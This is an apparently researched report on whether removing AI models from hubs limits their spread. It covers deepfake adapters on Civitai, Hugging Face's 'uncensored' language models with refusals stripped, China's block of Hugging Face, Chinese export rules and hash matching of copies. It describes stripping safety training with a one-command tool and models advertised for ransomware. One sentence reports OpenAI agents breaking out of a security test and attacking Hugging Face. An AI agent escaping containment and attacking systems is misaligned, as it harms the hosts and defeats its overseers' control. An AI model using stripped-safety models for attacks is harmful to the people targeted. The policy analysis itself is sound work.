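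Download figures don't show how large that loss was. In Wang and colleagues' study, listings on the archive index average about 23,000 downloads, compared with 1,549 on Civitai and 699 on Hugging Face. The index's higher average may not mean that it reaches more people than the hub it copies, because it takes its descriptions from other hubs and may take their download counts too. The most popular model in the study, with 19 million downloads, appears on the index as a copy from SeaArt, and that listing alone raises the index's average by almost 2,300. The Hugging Face figure may also cover only a month, as download counts elsewhere on the site do.

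The upload figures can't show whether people kept trying to upload models of real people after the ban, or how many of those models Civitai stopped. The ban came on May 22, so it could affect only the last ten days of May, and models of real people are a small part of what Wang and colleagues counted. The steady total of about 450 a month does show that developers of sexual and copyright-infringing models stayed on Civitai. Maiberg doubted that Civitai could detect models of people who are not famous, because an automated system would not recognise them. A researcher could test this by repeating Wagner and Cetinic's collection for the months after May 2025 and examining a sample of new adapters by hand.

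Some users need neither a copy of the model file nor a powerful computer, because a company will run the model for them. Wang and colleagues looked at two companies that offer image models through an API and found 3,930 of the listed models there, including 151 models of real people. Of the 3,930, 1,517 matched listings on the archive index. The companies don't publish usage figures, so it is unclear how many people use these models.

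In May 2026, a year after the ban, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for seven words that they regard as coded signals of abusive use. They found more than 29,000 publicly available models, most of them on Civitai, where they counted only models for adult content. One of the words was "realistic", which also appears in the names of many ordinary models, and they warn that a match doesn't prove a model is abusive. They had not run the same search before the ban, so the figure can't show whether the ban reduced the number of such models. It does suggest that Civitai still offered many sexual image models, which people could use with an adapter obtained elsewhere.

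Kamachee and colleagues nevertheless argue that removals are worthwhile even when copies survive. They cite research on film and music piracy, including a finding that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%, even though determined people could still find the pirated files. They expect the extra effort of finding removed models to deter people from making deepfakes too, especially as many who make them are teenagers with little technical skill.

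The comparison with piracy is helpful but incomplete, because a person who gives up on a pirated film can rent it, whereas someone who wants a fake nude image of a classmate has no legal substitute. Some will give up, which is the aim, and others will turn to a "nudify" website that needs no adapter. Kamachee and colleagues' data suggest that users readily choose another tool. Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2 of Stable Diffusion, and Civitai has 186 adult-content models based on that version, compared with 37,075 based on version 1 and 19,015 based on SDXL, a later version.

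Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied deepfake images on three forums from November 2024 to September 2025. That period includes the Civitai ban, but they designed the study to measure the effects of the Take It Down Act and the closure of MrDeepfakes. For each forum, they combined activity in its other pornographic sections to estimate how the deepfake section would have developed without those two events. Posts or requests for deepfakes rose above the estimate on all three forums and stayed above it for a long time, though on one forum the rise began before the House passed the Act.

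Civitai's ban could have cut off most people's supply of models without a visible fall in the number of new deepfakes on these forums. Former users of MrDeepfakes may have moved there and brought old images with them, and anyone who had downloaded an adapter before May could go on using it. The forums also attract committed users, who are the most likely to have saved models or to know where the archive is. The counts would not include a teenager who looked for a classmate's face on Civitai in June, found nothing and gave up.

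## Language models with safety training removed: a census of copies

Developers usually train a language model to refuse dangerous requests before they publish its weights. Other people then remove this training and post the results on Hugging Face, labelled "uncensored" or "abliterated". Hugging Face has never deleted these models en masse, as Civitai did with its models of real people, so nobody can study the effects. But a census of the copies gives some idea of what a mass deletion would involve.

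Garcia, May and colleagues at 10a Labs, a research company, published the census in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* in September 2026. They concluded that these models "persist regardless of upstream removal" because deleting the original upload achieves little once other accounts have copied it. But they also found that a handful of accounts made most of the copies, which could support the opposite conclusion.

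### What the census counted

Garcia and colleagues searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and collected everything posted by 15 producers they already knew to be prolific. They looked at repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and found 17,727 candidates. The language model GPT-5 rejected about 30% of these and sorted the other 12,360 into four groups:

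- 3,471 original models, whose safety behaviour someone had deliberately changed;
- 8,164 compressed redistributions, which repackage an existing uncensored model so that it runs on ordinary computers;
- 547 merges, which blend an uncensored model with others;
- 178 malicious datasets.

Each original therefore has 2.4 redistributions on average, but they are spread unevenly. Other accounts repackaged one producer's 192 originals about 1,800 times, or more than nine times each on average. The remaining originals average about 1.9 copies. A single deletion could remove a model from the hub only if it has no copies, and Garcia and colleagues don't report how many originals have none.

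Nobody checked GPT-5's decisions by hand, and its 90% accuracy in the study of image models was on a different task. The search also relied on uploaders' names and descriptions for their models, so it would probably have missed any uncensored model that wasn't labelled as one.

Most accounts either make the models or copy them, but not both. The census found at least 1,055 producers and 1,011 redistributors, and only 24% of the producers also redistributed. Most producers (61%) had posted a single model. Redistribution is far more concentrated, and three accounts posted 4,205 of the 8,164 copies (52%). The largest, which posted 2,905, describes itself as a team, automates part of the work and takes requests from the public.

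### Why 2.4 copies may not mean 2.4 chances of survival

The census counts repositories, so it can count one model several times. The second-largest redistributor, an account called Triangle104, made a separate repository for each level of compression. One model with 8 billion weights appears six times in *Llama*, a Triangle104 collection on Hugging Face. If the account uploaded every uncensored model six times, its 936 redistributions contained only about 156 different models.

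Six versions of a model on one account give users a choice of file size, but all six disappear if the account does. The census doesn't measure how many separate decisions it would take to remove a model. Garcia and colleagues counted only redistributions on Hugging Face, so a single company could remove all 8,164 of them.

Garcia and colleagues also did not track what happened after any removals. They used the number of copies, the separate accounts that hold them and the existence of other registries to infer that models persist. This is reasonable evidence that deleting one repository often fails to make a model unavailable, but it can't show how often.

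### The disappearance of Triangle104

The Hugging Face account Triangle104 was still online in early March 2026, when its profile listed a model published about a month earlier. By the time the census came out, the profile and its models were gone from the site. Those models made up 11% of all the redistributions in the study.

Garcia and colleagues write that the account "has been removed" but don't say who removed it or why, and neither Hugging Face nor the owner seems to have explained the removal publicly. Hugging Face may have closed the account for breaking its rules, or the owner may have deleted it.

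Storage costs are another possibility. In December 2024, julien-c of Hugging Face wrote that public storage was free and unlimited except in cases of blatant abuse. On February 26, 2026, Hugging Face (2026) began selling extra public storage. In *[QUANTING UPDATE]*, an early 2026 discussion among people who compress models, one group with about 50 TB of files described clearing out old ones. Hugging Face's *Storage limits* lists an extra 50 TB at $500 a month, which is a lot for a hobbyist to pay.

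No evidence links these charges to Triangle104. But the discussion shows that copies can disappear even when no one removes them for safety reasons. One participant feared that old models would become "hard or impossible to find". Another acknowledged that most models in one less common format had no alternative copy.

Garcia and colleagues write that Triangle104's redistributions "continue to persist as downstream copies across the ecosystem", but they don't report searching for these copies, so this is an assumption. It is probably right for many of the models, because the account mainly repackaged other people's work. For example, one of its pages describes an automatic conversion of another producer's model, made with a tool that runs on Hugging Face. Anyone who can still get the original can repeat the conversion.

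Models the account's owner created would be harder to replace. The profile mentioned "personal merges", which had no original on another account, so they may be gone if nobody copied them.

The disappearance may have affected few users. In the *Llama* collection, two versions of an uncensored model had 114 and 157 downloads, and several other files had fewer than 20. People looking for a compressed copy could often have found one from a larger redistributor.

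A researcher with the census data could replace these guesses with a measurement. Triangle104's pages listed their source models, so it should be possible to check how many of the 936 are still available elsewhere, and in what form. Revisiting all 12,360 repositories would show which others had disappeared, and searching for copies of those would give a survival rate.

### Ollama and ease of installation

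For the census, Garcia and colleagues also searched GitHub and identified 1,643 applications that include, recommend or default to an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37% of them, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each.

They classed 411 of the 1,643 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, meaning that people could use them for legitimate or harmful purposes. The malicious category is broad, covering tools for hacking and fraud as well as content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. Only nine repositories were dedicated malware generators. All the applications together had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks), an average of about seven each, so most probably have few users.

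Developers seem to choose models that are easy to install. The README files of 43% of the applications mention Ollama, a program that can fetch a model with one command, while 14% mention a direct download from Hugging Face. One family of uncensored models powers 30% of the applications. Garcia and colleagues attribute this mainly to the family's place in Ollama's registry and secondarily to how many models its creator has published.

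New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025, with growth accelerating from mid-2025. The supply of uncensored models didn't surge until November 2025, after a new tool had made them much easier to produce, so that surge can't have caused the earlier growth in applications.

Ollama's growth may not have caused it either, because AI coding tools were improving over the same period and made every kind of application easier to write. A README that mentions Ollama doesn't show where the model came from, since Ollama is both a registry and a program that can run files from elsewhere. The 43% is better evidence of the software that developers expect people to have than of where people get the weights.

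Ollama's own figures show heavy use of its registry. The producer with 192 originals on Hugging Face also posts on Ollama, where its profile in June 2026 showed 672,800 downloads for a modified version of a DeepSeek model and 175,300 for another based on Qwen. Some of these will be repeat or automatic downloads, but the counts are still far above those for Triangle104's files. Deleting the Hugging Face originals would not affect the Ollama copies.

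When a model is also on Ollama, a second host must therefore decide to remove it. If two hosts each have a 90% chance of removing a model and decide independently, it survives on at least one of them 19% of the time, compared with 10% for a single host. The hosts do sometimes act at different times. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026, when Hugging Face disabled five "uncensored" models that contained malware, a copy was still live on Ollama.

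But if most casual users want to install a model with one command, two companies' decisions would affect most of them. A file that survives only in an obscure repository or a torrent is of little use to someone who doesn't know how to load it.

### Two readings of the same numbers

Garcia and colleagues argue that removing originals "does not meaningfully reduce availability", but they also call the redistributors the ecosystem's "narrowest point". The table shows what would have remained on Hugging Face at the time of the census if the largest accounts of each type had been closed.

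| Accounts closed | Originals left | Redistributions left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,471 | 8,164 |
| The 22 most productive producers | About 2,400 | Up to 8,164 |
| The three largest redistributors | 3,471 | 3,959 |

The second row is marked "up to" because some producers also redistribute. Closing three redistributors would remove about four times as many repositories as closing 22 producers, and would cut the average from 2.4 redistributions per original to 1.1. Because that average is still above one, a hub that closed only those three would inconvenience users without making most models unavailable.

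Closing the third-largest redistributor's account would mostly delete ordinary models. The redistributor had posted more than 26,000 models, of which 364 were uncensored. Garcia and colleagues put the uncensored share at 6%, but these counts give only 1.4%. Either share is small, so the hub would do better to remove individual repositories.

At five minutes each, one moderator could review all 12,360 repositories in about 1,030 hours, or six months of full-time work. Uploads peaked in early 2026 at between 879 and 1,077 a month, and reviewing those would take another 73 to 90 hours a month. A company that hosts more than 3 million models could afford this.

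The estimate assumes that uploaders keep labelling their models. After a ban, they would have reason to use uninformative names, as the archivists of Civitai's models did. Moderators would then need to recognise uncensored models from their weights or behaviour, though casual users would also have trouble finding them.

Redistributors copy models from producers' public pages, so if the hub refused a model at upload, they would have nothing to copy there. The claim that removing originals is futile therefore applies only to originals that have been up long enough for someone to repackage them. The census doesn't show how long that usually takes.

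The strongest evidence that platform controls are futile is how easily people can make a replacement model. The tool released in late 2025 reduced the work of removing safety training to one command. Producers posted about 89 new originals a month before its release and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. When Meta tried to recall LLaMA, people who had missed the leak needed someone else's copy. Someone who can't find an uncensored model now can often make one by modifying the official version, which Hugging Face legitimately hosts.

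Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could do this, but he distinguishes it from offering the finished models to everyone. He was interviewed for *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the news site Transformer.

### What Hugging Face has removed

Hugging Face has not tried to remove uncensored models as a category. Stokel-Walker reported on November 11, 2026, that in July the hub had hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as uncensored, abliterated or similar, and that many remained. The census counted 12,360 models, but by keyword search rather than by tag, so the lower figure doesn't show a decline.

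The company's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model that no longer refuses requests can help with all three even if it was not designed to. Whether a model breaks the rule therefore depends largely on the uploader's purpose, and the easiest evidence of that purpose is what they write on the page.

One removal seems to fit this reading. In early October, Hugging Face took down the modified GLM-5.3 that archivists later cited as a warning. The uploader had described it in its name as "abliterated for offensive cyber". The same uploader's other models stayed online, including another GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, though users had to accept conditions before downloading that one. The deleted version may have had extra training for cyberattacks. If it did not, removing it did little to limit access to its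 capabilities, because a similar model was still available.

Even the label doesn't explain all of Hugging Face's decisions. Stokel-Walker found another modified GLM-5.3 still online, with a page describing it as "built for offensive cybersecurity". Its creators claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware and keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one such model and left others. It has also been selective with deepfake tools. It removed some after press reports, but most of the uploaders appeared to keep their accounts, according to Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* (2026).

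GLM-5.3 is a much more serious case than most models in the census. In Anthropic's tests, it turned known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts. Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had not released to the public, succeeded in 56. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reported that once Anthropic had removed GLM-5.3's safety training, the model refused only 6% of harmful requests. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, but the result suggests that which uncensored models platforms remove matters more than how many.

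GLM-5.3 takes an enormous amount of computing power to run, but 41% of the models in the census have between 3 and 8 billion weights and can run on a laptop. The largest models also cost the most to store and share. The most dangerous uncensored models may therefore have the fewest independent copies, which would make them better targets for removal than the average of 2.4 copies suggests. Garcia and colleagues don't break down the copies by model size, so this remains to be checked.

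### The case for hosting these models

Security workers sometimes need a model to do what safety training is meant to prevent. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face's systems with tens of thousands of automated actions. The company tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it switched to a Chinese open model, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026). Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said at a conference in November that the company could adapt an open model to security research and run it on its own machines. He also acknowledged that the same features can help attackers, as ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reported.

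This is a good argument for open weights, but a weaker one for hosting thousands of uncensored models without restrictions. The accounts of the attack don't indicate that Hugging Face used a model whose refusals somebody had already removed, and a security team that can adapt a model itself may not need one.

A letter that more than 70 companies signed in July has the same limitation. The companies argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A hub could accept that argument and still refuse to host models advertised for ransomware.

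Researchers and small security firms have a better case for using ready-made models, because they may lack the time or equipment to make their own. Tom's Hardware describes uncensored models as mainly intended for simulated attacks that test a system's defences. The census only partly supports this, since cybersecurity tools make up 16% of the applications and general chatbots more than twice that. Many people just want a chatbot that doesn't refuse them. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the one-command tool, told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals merely "turns a model into an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make such tools possible, said he felt "a bit torn".

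Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of public policy, has said the company has to be permissive towards contributors. Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source* reports her concern that repeated attacks could force open platforms to restrict access. One option is to let only verified members publish models, which would hinder independent researchers and amateurs.

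Gating the most capable uncensored models would be a narrower restriction. A security researcher could still apply for access, while a casual user would face a delay and have to give a name. The gate would fail if a redistributor gained access and posted an ungated copy, so Hugging Face would have to require the same gate on every copy it hosts. It could start with the largest redistributor, which accounted for 36% of the redistributions in the census.

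## ModelScope, Hugging Face mirrors and China's block

Even if Hugging Face put a gate on every copy of a model it hosts, a redistributor could still post the model on a hub in another country, most obviously Alibaba's ModelScope. It is hard to predict from the removal of a single model how many users would follow. China's block is a larger case, because it cut off the country's internet users from all of Hugging Face in 2023.

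### How China cut off Hugging Face

Access to Hugging Face from China first failed in May 2023. Rest of World (2024), a technology news site, reported that the block began on May 7, according to a measurement system called GFWeb. In *Hugging Face Blocked! “Self-Castrating” China’s ML Development + Jordan at APEC*, L-Squared, an anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, found a matching complaint from May 8 on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. L-Squared added that service soon resumed but had stopped again by September 12.

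Hugging Face confirmed its accessibility issues in China on October 20. A spokesperson said there was "not much we can do against government regulations for now" (Matsakis, 2023, *Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms ‘regrettable accessibility issues’ in China*).

The government's reason for the block is unclear. L-Squared and Matsakis suspected that it was linked to China's rules on generative AI, which took effect on August 15, 2023, and require public AI services to follow strict controls on online speech. But the first failure came three months earlier, so the rules can't be the whole explanation unless officials acted before they took effect. L-Squared suggested that the government also wanted to push developers towards Chinese platforms. One engineer in Beijing spent almost a month calling and emailing government departments to get the site restored. The departments passed him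 from one to another, and none accepted responsibility.

China's firewall could not easily have blocked only the models that officials disliked. When a browser opens an encrypted connection, it sends the website's name in readable form, then encrypts everything else, including which page the user wants. Hoang and Feamster (2024) explain in *Measuring the Great Firewall's Multi-layered Web Filtering Apparatus* that the firewall reads this name and, if it is on a blocklist, sends both computers a forged message to end the connection. The firewall can therefore block all traffic to Hugging Face's domain, but it can't detect which model someone is downloading. A copy of the site under another name gets through until censors add that name to the list.

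Few recent measurements of the block exist. On November 30, 2026, the censorship tracker Voidly's page *Is Hugging Face blocked in China?* showed no verdict because Voidly had paused its live checks. An undated note on the page describes access from mainland China as "frequently unreliable". China has also obstructed one of the main tools for checking. Xynou and Yachmeneva (2023) reported in *China started blocking OONI* that the country had blocked OONI's website and censorship-testing app since July 7, 2023.

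Tests run from abroad miss some blocks. Hoang and Feamster found about 1,000 domains that the firewall blocked only for requests from inside China. Users in a Hugging Face forum thread, *Hf.space has been blocked in China*, reported that the separate domain for the hub's demonstration apps had also become unreachable. The block on the main site is probably still in force, but nobody outside the government can say with much confidence how complete it is.

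### Who lost access

The block affected users unequally. Researchers at companies and universities often had a legal way to use a VPN, a service that routes traffic through another country, so they could keep downloading from Hugging Face. Amateurs and beginners were less likely to have a reliable VPN, and those who did had reason to be cautious. L-Squared describes a recent case in which a programmer had three years' salary confiscated for using one.

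Draft security requirements would have stopped companies that offered AI services to the Chinese public from training on information blocked in China, or from building on a model that had not been filed with the internet regulator, which would have ruled out nearly everything on Hugging Face. Companies could have downloaded the files through a VPN, but they would not have had the right to use them. Meta's copyright notices over LLaMA had put businesses in a similar position.

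Some observers expected the block to do lasting damage to Chinese AI, a prediction that now looks wrong. "We will inevitably be behind," one Zhihu user wrote. Xu's *China May Stay Permanently Behind the US in Generative AI* treated the block as one of the most significant and least discussed developments in the competition between the two countries. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reported that Chinese start-ups had made significant progress that summer in closing the gap with American companies.

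The block may still have done harm despite that recovery. The companies that trained the leading Chinese models were among the organisations best able to get around it, so their success is not evidence of how students who gave up were affected. Some of these companies also kept publishing on Hugging Face, where their foreign users were. Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 23* lists Alibaba, DeepSeek and BAAI, a state-affiliated research institute, among the organisations with a presence there.

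### What Chinese users had instead

Alibaba launched ModelScope in November 2022, before the block began. By the end of July 2023, ModelScope reported more than 1,000 models, 2 million developers and 45 million downloads. Madduri's *P2P-Accelerated AI Model Downloads*, from March 2026, put its catalogue at more than 10,000 models, compared with more than 1 million on Hugging Face. Both figures are minimums. Hugging Face reported over 3 million models six months later, so ModelScope may also have many more than 10,000.

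ModelScope's catalogue grew tenfold, but Hugging Face's also grew about eightfold over a similar period, from 365,000 models in October 2023 to over 3 million in September 2026. ModelScope's growth is therefore not evidence that Chinese users moved there because they had lost access to Hugging Face, though they may well have.

The other Chinese sites were weaker substitutes at first. Gitee, a government-backed code-sharing site, had over 10 million users at the end of 2022. When L-Squared searched it for "Llama" in October 2023, it found about 200 results, compared with more than 9,000 on Hugging Face. Baidu's AI Studio accepted only models built with Baidu's own software, so most developers would have had to convert their models first. L-Squared also found that Chinese companies were reluctant to put their models on a competitor's hub. Hugging Face avoided this problem because no technology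 giant controlled it at the time.

Mirrors of Hugging Face filled part of the gap. According to Voidly's note, domestic mirrors are widely used in China. A mirror gives users Hugging Face's catalogue through a domain that the firewall doesn't yet block, so it can offer far more models than ModelScope without anyone having to upload them again.

The Chinese government can still act against the operator of a mirror hosted in China. Any website hosted there has to register with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and obtain a licence. Hoang and Feamster found this requirement enforced in data centres belonging to two large cloud companies, including Alibaba, where equipment redirected visitors from unregistered sites to a warning page. A mirror hosted abroad avoids registration, but censors can add its domain name to the same blocklist as Hugging Face. The mirrors may have lasted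 because officials tolerate them, which could change.

### Switching hubs with a setting

Changing hubs takes little effort when software supports more than one. Xinference, a program for running models on one's own computers, downloads from Hugging Face by default. According to its *Download Sources* guide, the program switches to ModelScope automatically when it detects that the computer's language is Simplified Chinese. Other users can switch with one setting, and the guide also lists a mirror for anyone who has trouble connecting to Hugging Face.

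Larger organisations have similar tools. Dragonfly, the private file-sharing system that Madduri recommends to companies, accepts Hugging Face and ModelScope addresses in almost the same format, and his examples download DeepSeek-R1 from either hub. The developers may later let machines combine pieces of a model from both hubs when each has the same files, which would be useful only if the catalogues overlap.

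If Hugging Face removed a model that was also on ModelScope, a Xinference user with a Chinese-language computer might not notice, because the software would already be downloading from ModelScope. An English-speaking user would see a failed download, but could fix it in a minute after learning about the setting that switches the source to ModelScope. Changing that setting is far easier than joining a torrent, and most casual users could manage it.

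The setting helps only if ModelScope hosts the model. According to Xinference's guide, not every model is available there, so users should check each model's page. Madduri describes ModelScope's coverage as particularly strong for Chinese models, and in his hypothetical example, a team gets Llama from Hugging Face and Qwen from ModelScope. Switching is therefore easy for a popular Chinese model but could be hard for an obscure Western one that nobody has copied.

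Madduri's software can send an access token to either hub, so both can restrict who downloads a model. But if someone copies a gated model from Hugging Face to ModelScope, the copy is gated only if the new uploader or ModelScope adds a gate, and the original developer has no list of who downloads it. A mirror could preserve the gate by passing each user's token to Hugging Face, which would check whether that user has access. If the mirror stored the files itself, its operator would have to decide who could download them.

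A researcher could measure how often copies on ModelScope lack the original's gate by sampling gated models from Hugging Face, searching ModelScope for files with the same hashes, and checking whether users need approval to download them. Recording who uploaded each copy would also show whether a few accounts were responsible for most of them, as with uncensored models on Hugging Face. If so, ModelScope could restore many of the missing gates by dealing with those accounts.

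### A blocked site and a removed model

Chinese developers coped easily with the block, which suggests that blocking a hub does little to keep models from people with some skill or an employer's support. It doesn't show that removing a single model would be equally ineffective.

China's block leaves the files on Hugging Face, so someone with a VPN can still download them from the original page. If Hugging Face deletes a model, a VPN doesn't help, and neither does a mirror that fetches files from Hugging Face on request. Only a site that had already stored its own copy would still have the model.

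Blocking a whole hub also creates much more demand for a replacement than removing one model, which would give nobody a reason to build a new hub. Every AI developer in China needed a source of models, so Alibaba had an audience for a hub and software makers had a reason to add a second source. But one surviving copy is enough to replace a single model, while replacing Hugging Face meant finding copies of hundreds of thousands of models.

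The two measures also differ in where they apply. China's block affected almost everyone in the country and hardly anyone outside it. Weeks after confirming the block, Hugging Face removed several models that imitated the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, singing, 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden*. That removal made the models' pages unavailable in every country. 404 Media found similar models of Joe Biden still online and questioned whether the company was applying its terms evenly.

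A government may limit a model's spread more by persuading a hub to delete it than by blocking the hub. Deletion removes the model from that site worldwide, while the country's own developers keep access to everything else there. The government still has to deal with copies on other hubs, where removal depends partly on each host's rules.

### ModelScope's rules

ModelScope is sometimes more restrictive than its American counterparts. For their census of image models, Wang and colleagues compared the policies of seven hubs across 17 kinds of content. By their reading, ModelScope prohibits or restricts nine of the 17, Hugging Face eight and Civitai ten. All three cover sexual content involving minors, deepfakes of real people, hate and intellectual property infringement. The table lists some subjects on which they differ.

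| Does the hub prohibit or restrict it? | ModelScope | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised poses and props | Yes | No | No |
| Realistic sexual content | Yes | No | No |
| Explicit anatomy and fetish content | Yes | No | Yes |
| Political misinformation | Yes | No | No |
| Death and injury | No | Yes | Yes |
| Intimidating criminal conduct | No | Yes | Yes |
| Illegal drugs and regulated goods | No | Yes | No |
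| Self-harm | No | No | Yes |

A "No" for ModelScope means only that Wang and colleagues found no such rule in its policy. Chinese law may still forbid the content, and Alibaba has more to lose from offending the Chinese government than a foreign company does.

Wang and colleagues found that four developers had pasted a list of 107 politically sensitive Chinese phrases, unrelated to the images, into the descriptions of 12 image models. The developers wanted to trace people who re-uploaded their work. If the description was copied along with the model, a strictly moderated site might also remove the copy. It is unclear whether this works, but the developers evidently expected re-uploads to reach sites that censor political speech.

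ModelScope would therefore be an unlikely refuge for a model banned from Civitai for producing pornography, because both hubs object to it. It is more useful when only one side objects. A language model that a US company wanted withdrawn for commercial reasons might survive there, since Chinese officials would have no obvious interest in removing it. In the earlier survival formula, a hub in another country makes a second decision, but how independent that decision is from the first depends on the kind of model.

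### Twenty models against 10,678

The census seems to show that ModelScope enforces its rules well. Wang and colleagues found only 20 image models advertised for restricted uses on ModelScope, compared with 10,678 on Civitai. The ModelScope models had about 11,600 downloads in total, an average of 581 each, while the Civitai models had about 16.5 million in total.

Much of the difference comes from what the two sites are for. Civitai, the image specialist, had 231,252 models in Wagner and Cetinic's January 2025 count. ModelScope is a general hub with a strong range of language models. If it had 10,000 models, the 20 would make up 0.2% of its catalogue, against about 4.6% for Civitai. That cuts the gap from a factor of 534 to one of about 23. (The Civitai share is too high, because the census counted each version of a model separately and took place more than a year later.)

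Hugging Face is a fairer comparison, since it is also a general hub. The census found 621 restricted-use models there, or about 0.06% of the 1 million models in Madduri's count. On these figures, ModelScope's share is three times as high. The ranking would reverse if ModelScope actually had 100,000 models and Hugging Face only 1 million, so the census can't show which hub has the lower share. It does undermine the idea that ModelScope's count of 20 proves strict moderation.

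Keyword search may explain some of the remaining gap with Civitai. The example search words that Wang and colleagues give are in English, and a search in English could easily miss a model with a Chinese name and description.

But the same method found 1,708 restricted-use models on LiblibAI, another Chinese site, which hosts image models. LiblibAI's policy covers 16 of the 17 kinds of content, more than ModelScope's or Civitai's, so the Chinese language and strict written rules do not by themselves explain ModelScope's count of 20. Since LiblibAI and Civitai both specialise in images, the most likely explanation is that people who make restricted-use models publish them where others want them, and most ModelScope users want something else.

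Moderators may also have removed many models before the census began, and a single search would miss these. A researcher could catch such removals by collecting new image models from ModelScope every day, without using keywords, and checking a month later which were gone.

### China's limits on foreign access

China may also become a less dependable source of models for the rest of the world. Reuters reported that the government was considering restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, The Straits Times, July 2026). Officials had discussed new export limits with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. American models such as Anthropic's Mythos had made them more concerned about protecting Chinese technology.

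The government published a proposal on October 16. It would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted. Companies would need a licence to export the weights of a model that meets any one of three conditions, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by a law firm:

- training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations;
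- the model has at least 2 trillion weights;
- it ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

At one byte per weight, a model with 2 trillion weights takes up 2 TB, about three times as much as DeepSeek-V3. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counted four Chinese models above that size and none that had reached the training-compute threshold. The largest had used about a fifth of it. The size rule will probably cover more models soon, because several Chinese developers were at or near 1 trillion weights and Alibaba planned models of 5 to 10 trillion. The top-ten condition is the hardest to predict, because it doesn't specify a ranking body and could cover a model that leads on a single narrow measure, such as usage.

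The proposal is lenient on open weights. Technology already public through open-source release would fall outside the controls, so the government would not try to recall existing models. Developers releasing a new model would qualify for an automatic licence. In Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a commerce ministry spokesperson said that such exports could go ahead upon registration. If officials never refuse, developers would only have to fill in a form before publishing.

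Using ModelScope instead of Hugging Face would probably not avoid the form. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, 谢 and 黄 (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua that the ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves out of China. A ModelScope page that foreigners can download from would seem to meet that test, just as an upload to an American site would. Companies could still sell foreigners access to a restricted model through an app or an API while keeping the weights in China, because the ministry does not count that as exporting the model.

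Although the list is still a proposal, companies have had to register with the ministry since October 16 before exporting any technology on it. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, gives licensing model weights for use abroad as an example of what they must register, and warns that the lenient treatment of open-source releases is only proposed. According to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, a social media account of China's state broadcaster announced on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases, so any delay from registration lasted less than a week.

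Other companies became more cautious. In November, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba had released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without weights. Before releasing their new models, Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The proposed ban on exporting some AI tools for writing malicious code may have influenced all three companies, though Alibaba could also have wanted to keep paying customers for itself.

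Alibaba's decision not to publish the weights limits access more than a takedown could, because without a leak there is nothing for redistributors to compress, LibreAGI to archive or mirrors to copy. Withholding weights is also the only measure in this case that works equally well on every hub, in China and abroad.

The licensing rules are not yet final. Public consultation closed on November 15, and on December 3 Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described them as a proposal. For now, a Chinese developer whose model exceeds the thresholds must notify the ministry before licensing it abroad, but doesn't need a licence under the new entries.

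## Experiments in recognising copies of a model

To keep out a model it has removed, a hub must recognise copies that people upload later. Names help little because uploaders choose them. The hub can instead compare the files, or measure the models to test whether one derives from another.

### File hashes

A hub has to read every byte of an uploaded file anyway, so it can compute a hash at the same time. SHA-256, a very common hash function, processes the file 64 bytes at a time and mixes each block into a running 256-bit value. The final value is the hash. To check an upload against a list of removed models, the hub looks up its hash, which takes a fraction of a second even if the list is long.

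Two different files practically never have the same SHA-256 hash, but shorter codes are less reliable. Civitai's developer page *ModelHash* lists several codes that the site can compute for a model file, including SHA-256 and CRC32. CRC32 has 32 bits and so about 4.3 billion possible values. A hub that checked 3 million files against a list of 1,000 CRC32 codes would make 3 billion comparisons and could expect 0.7 accidental matches. With SHA-256, the expected number has more than 60 zeros after the decimal point before the first non-zero digit.

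Hashing spreads every change in a file through the whole hash, so nearly identical files have hashes as different as those of unrelated files. The hash of a quantised copy therefore does not indicate which model it came from. A hub that listed the hashes of all 3,471 original uncensored models in the 10a Labs census would probably detect none of the 8,164 compressed redistributions.

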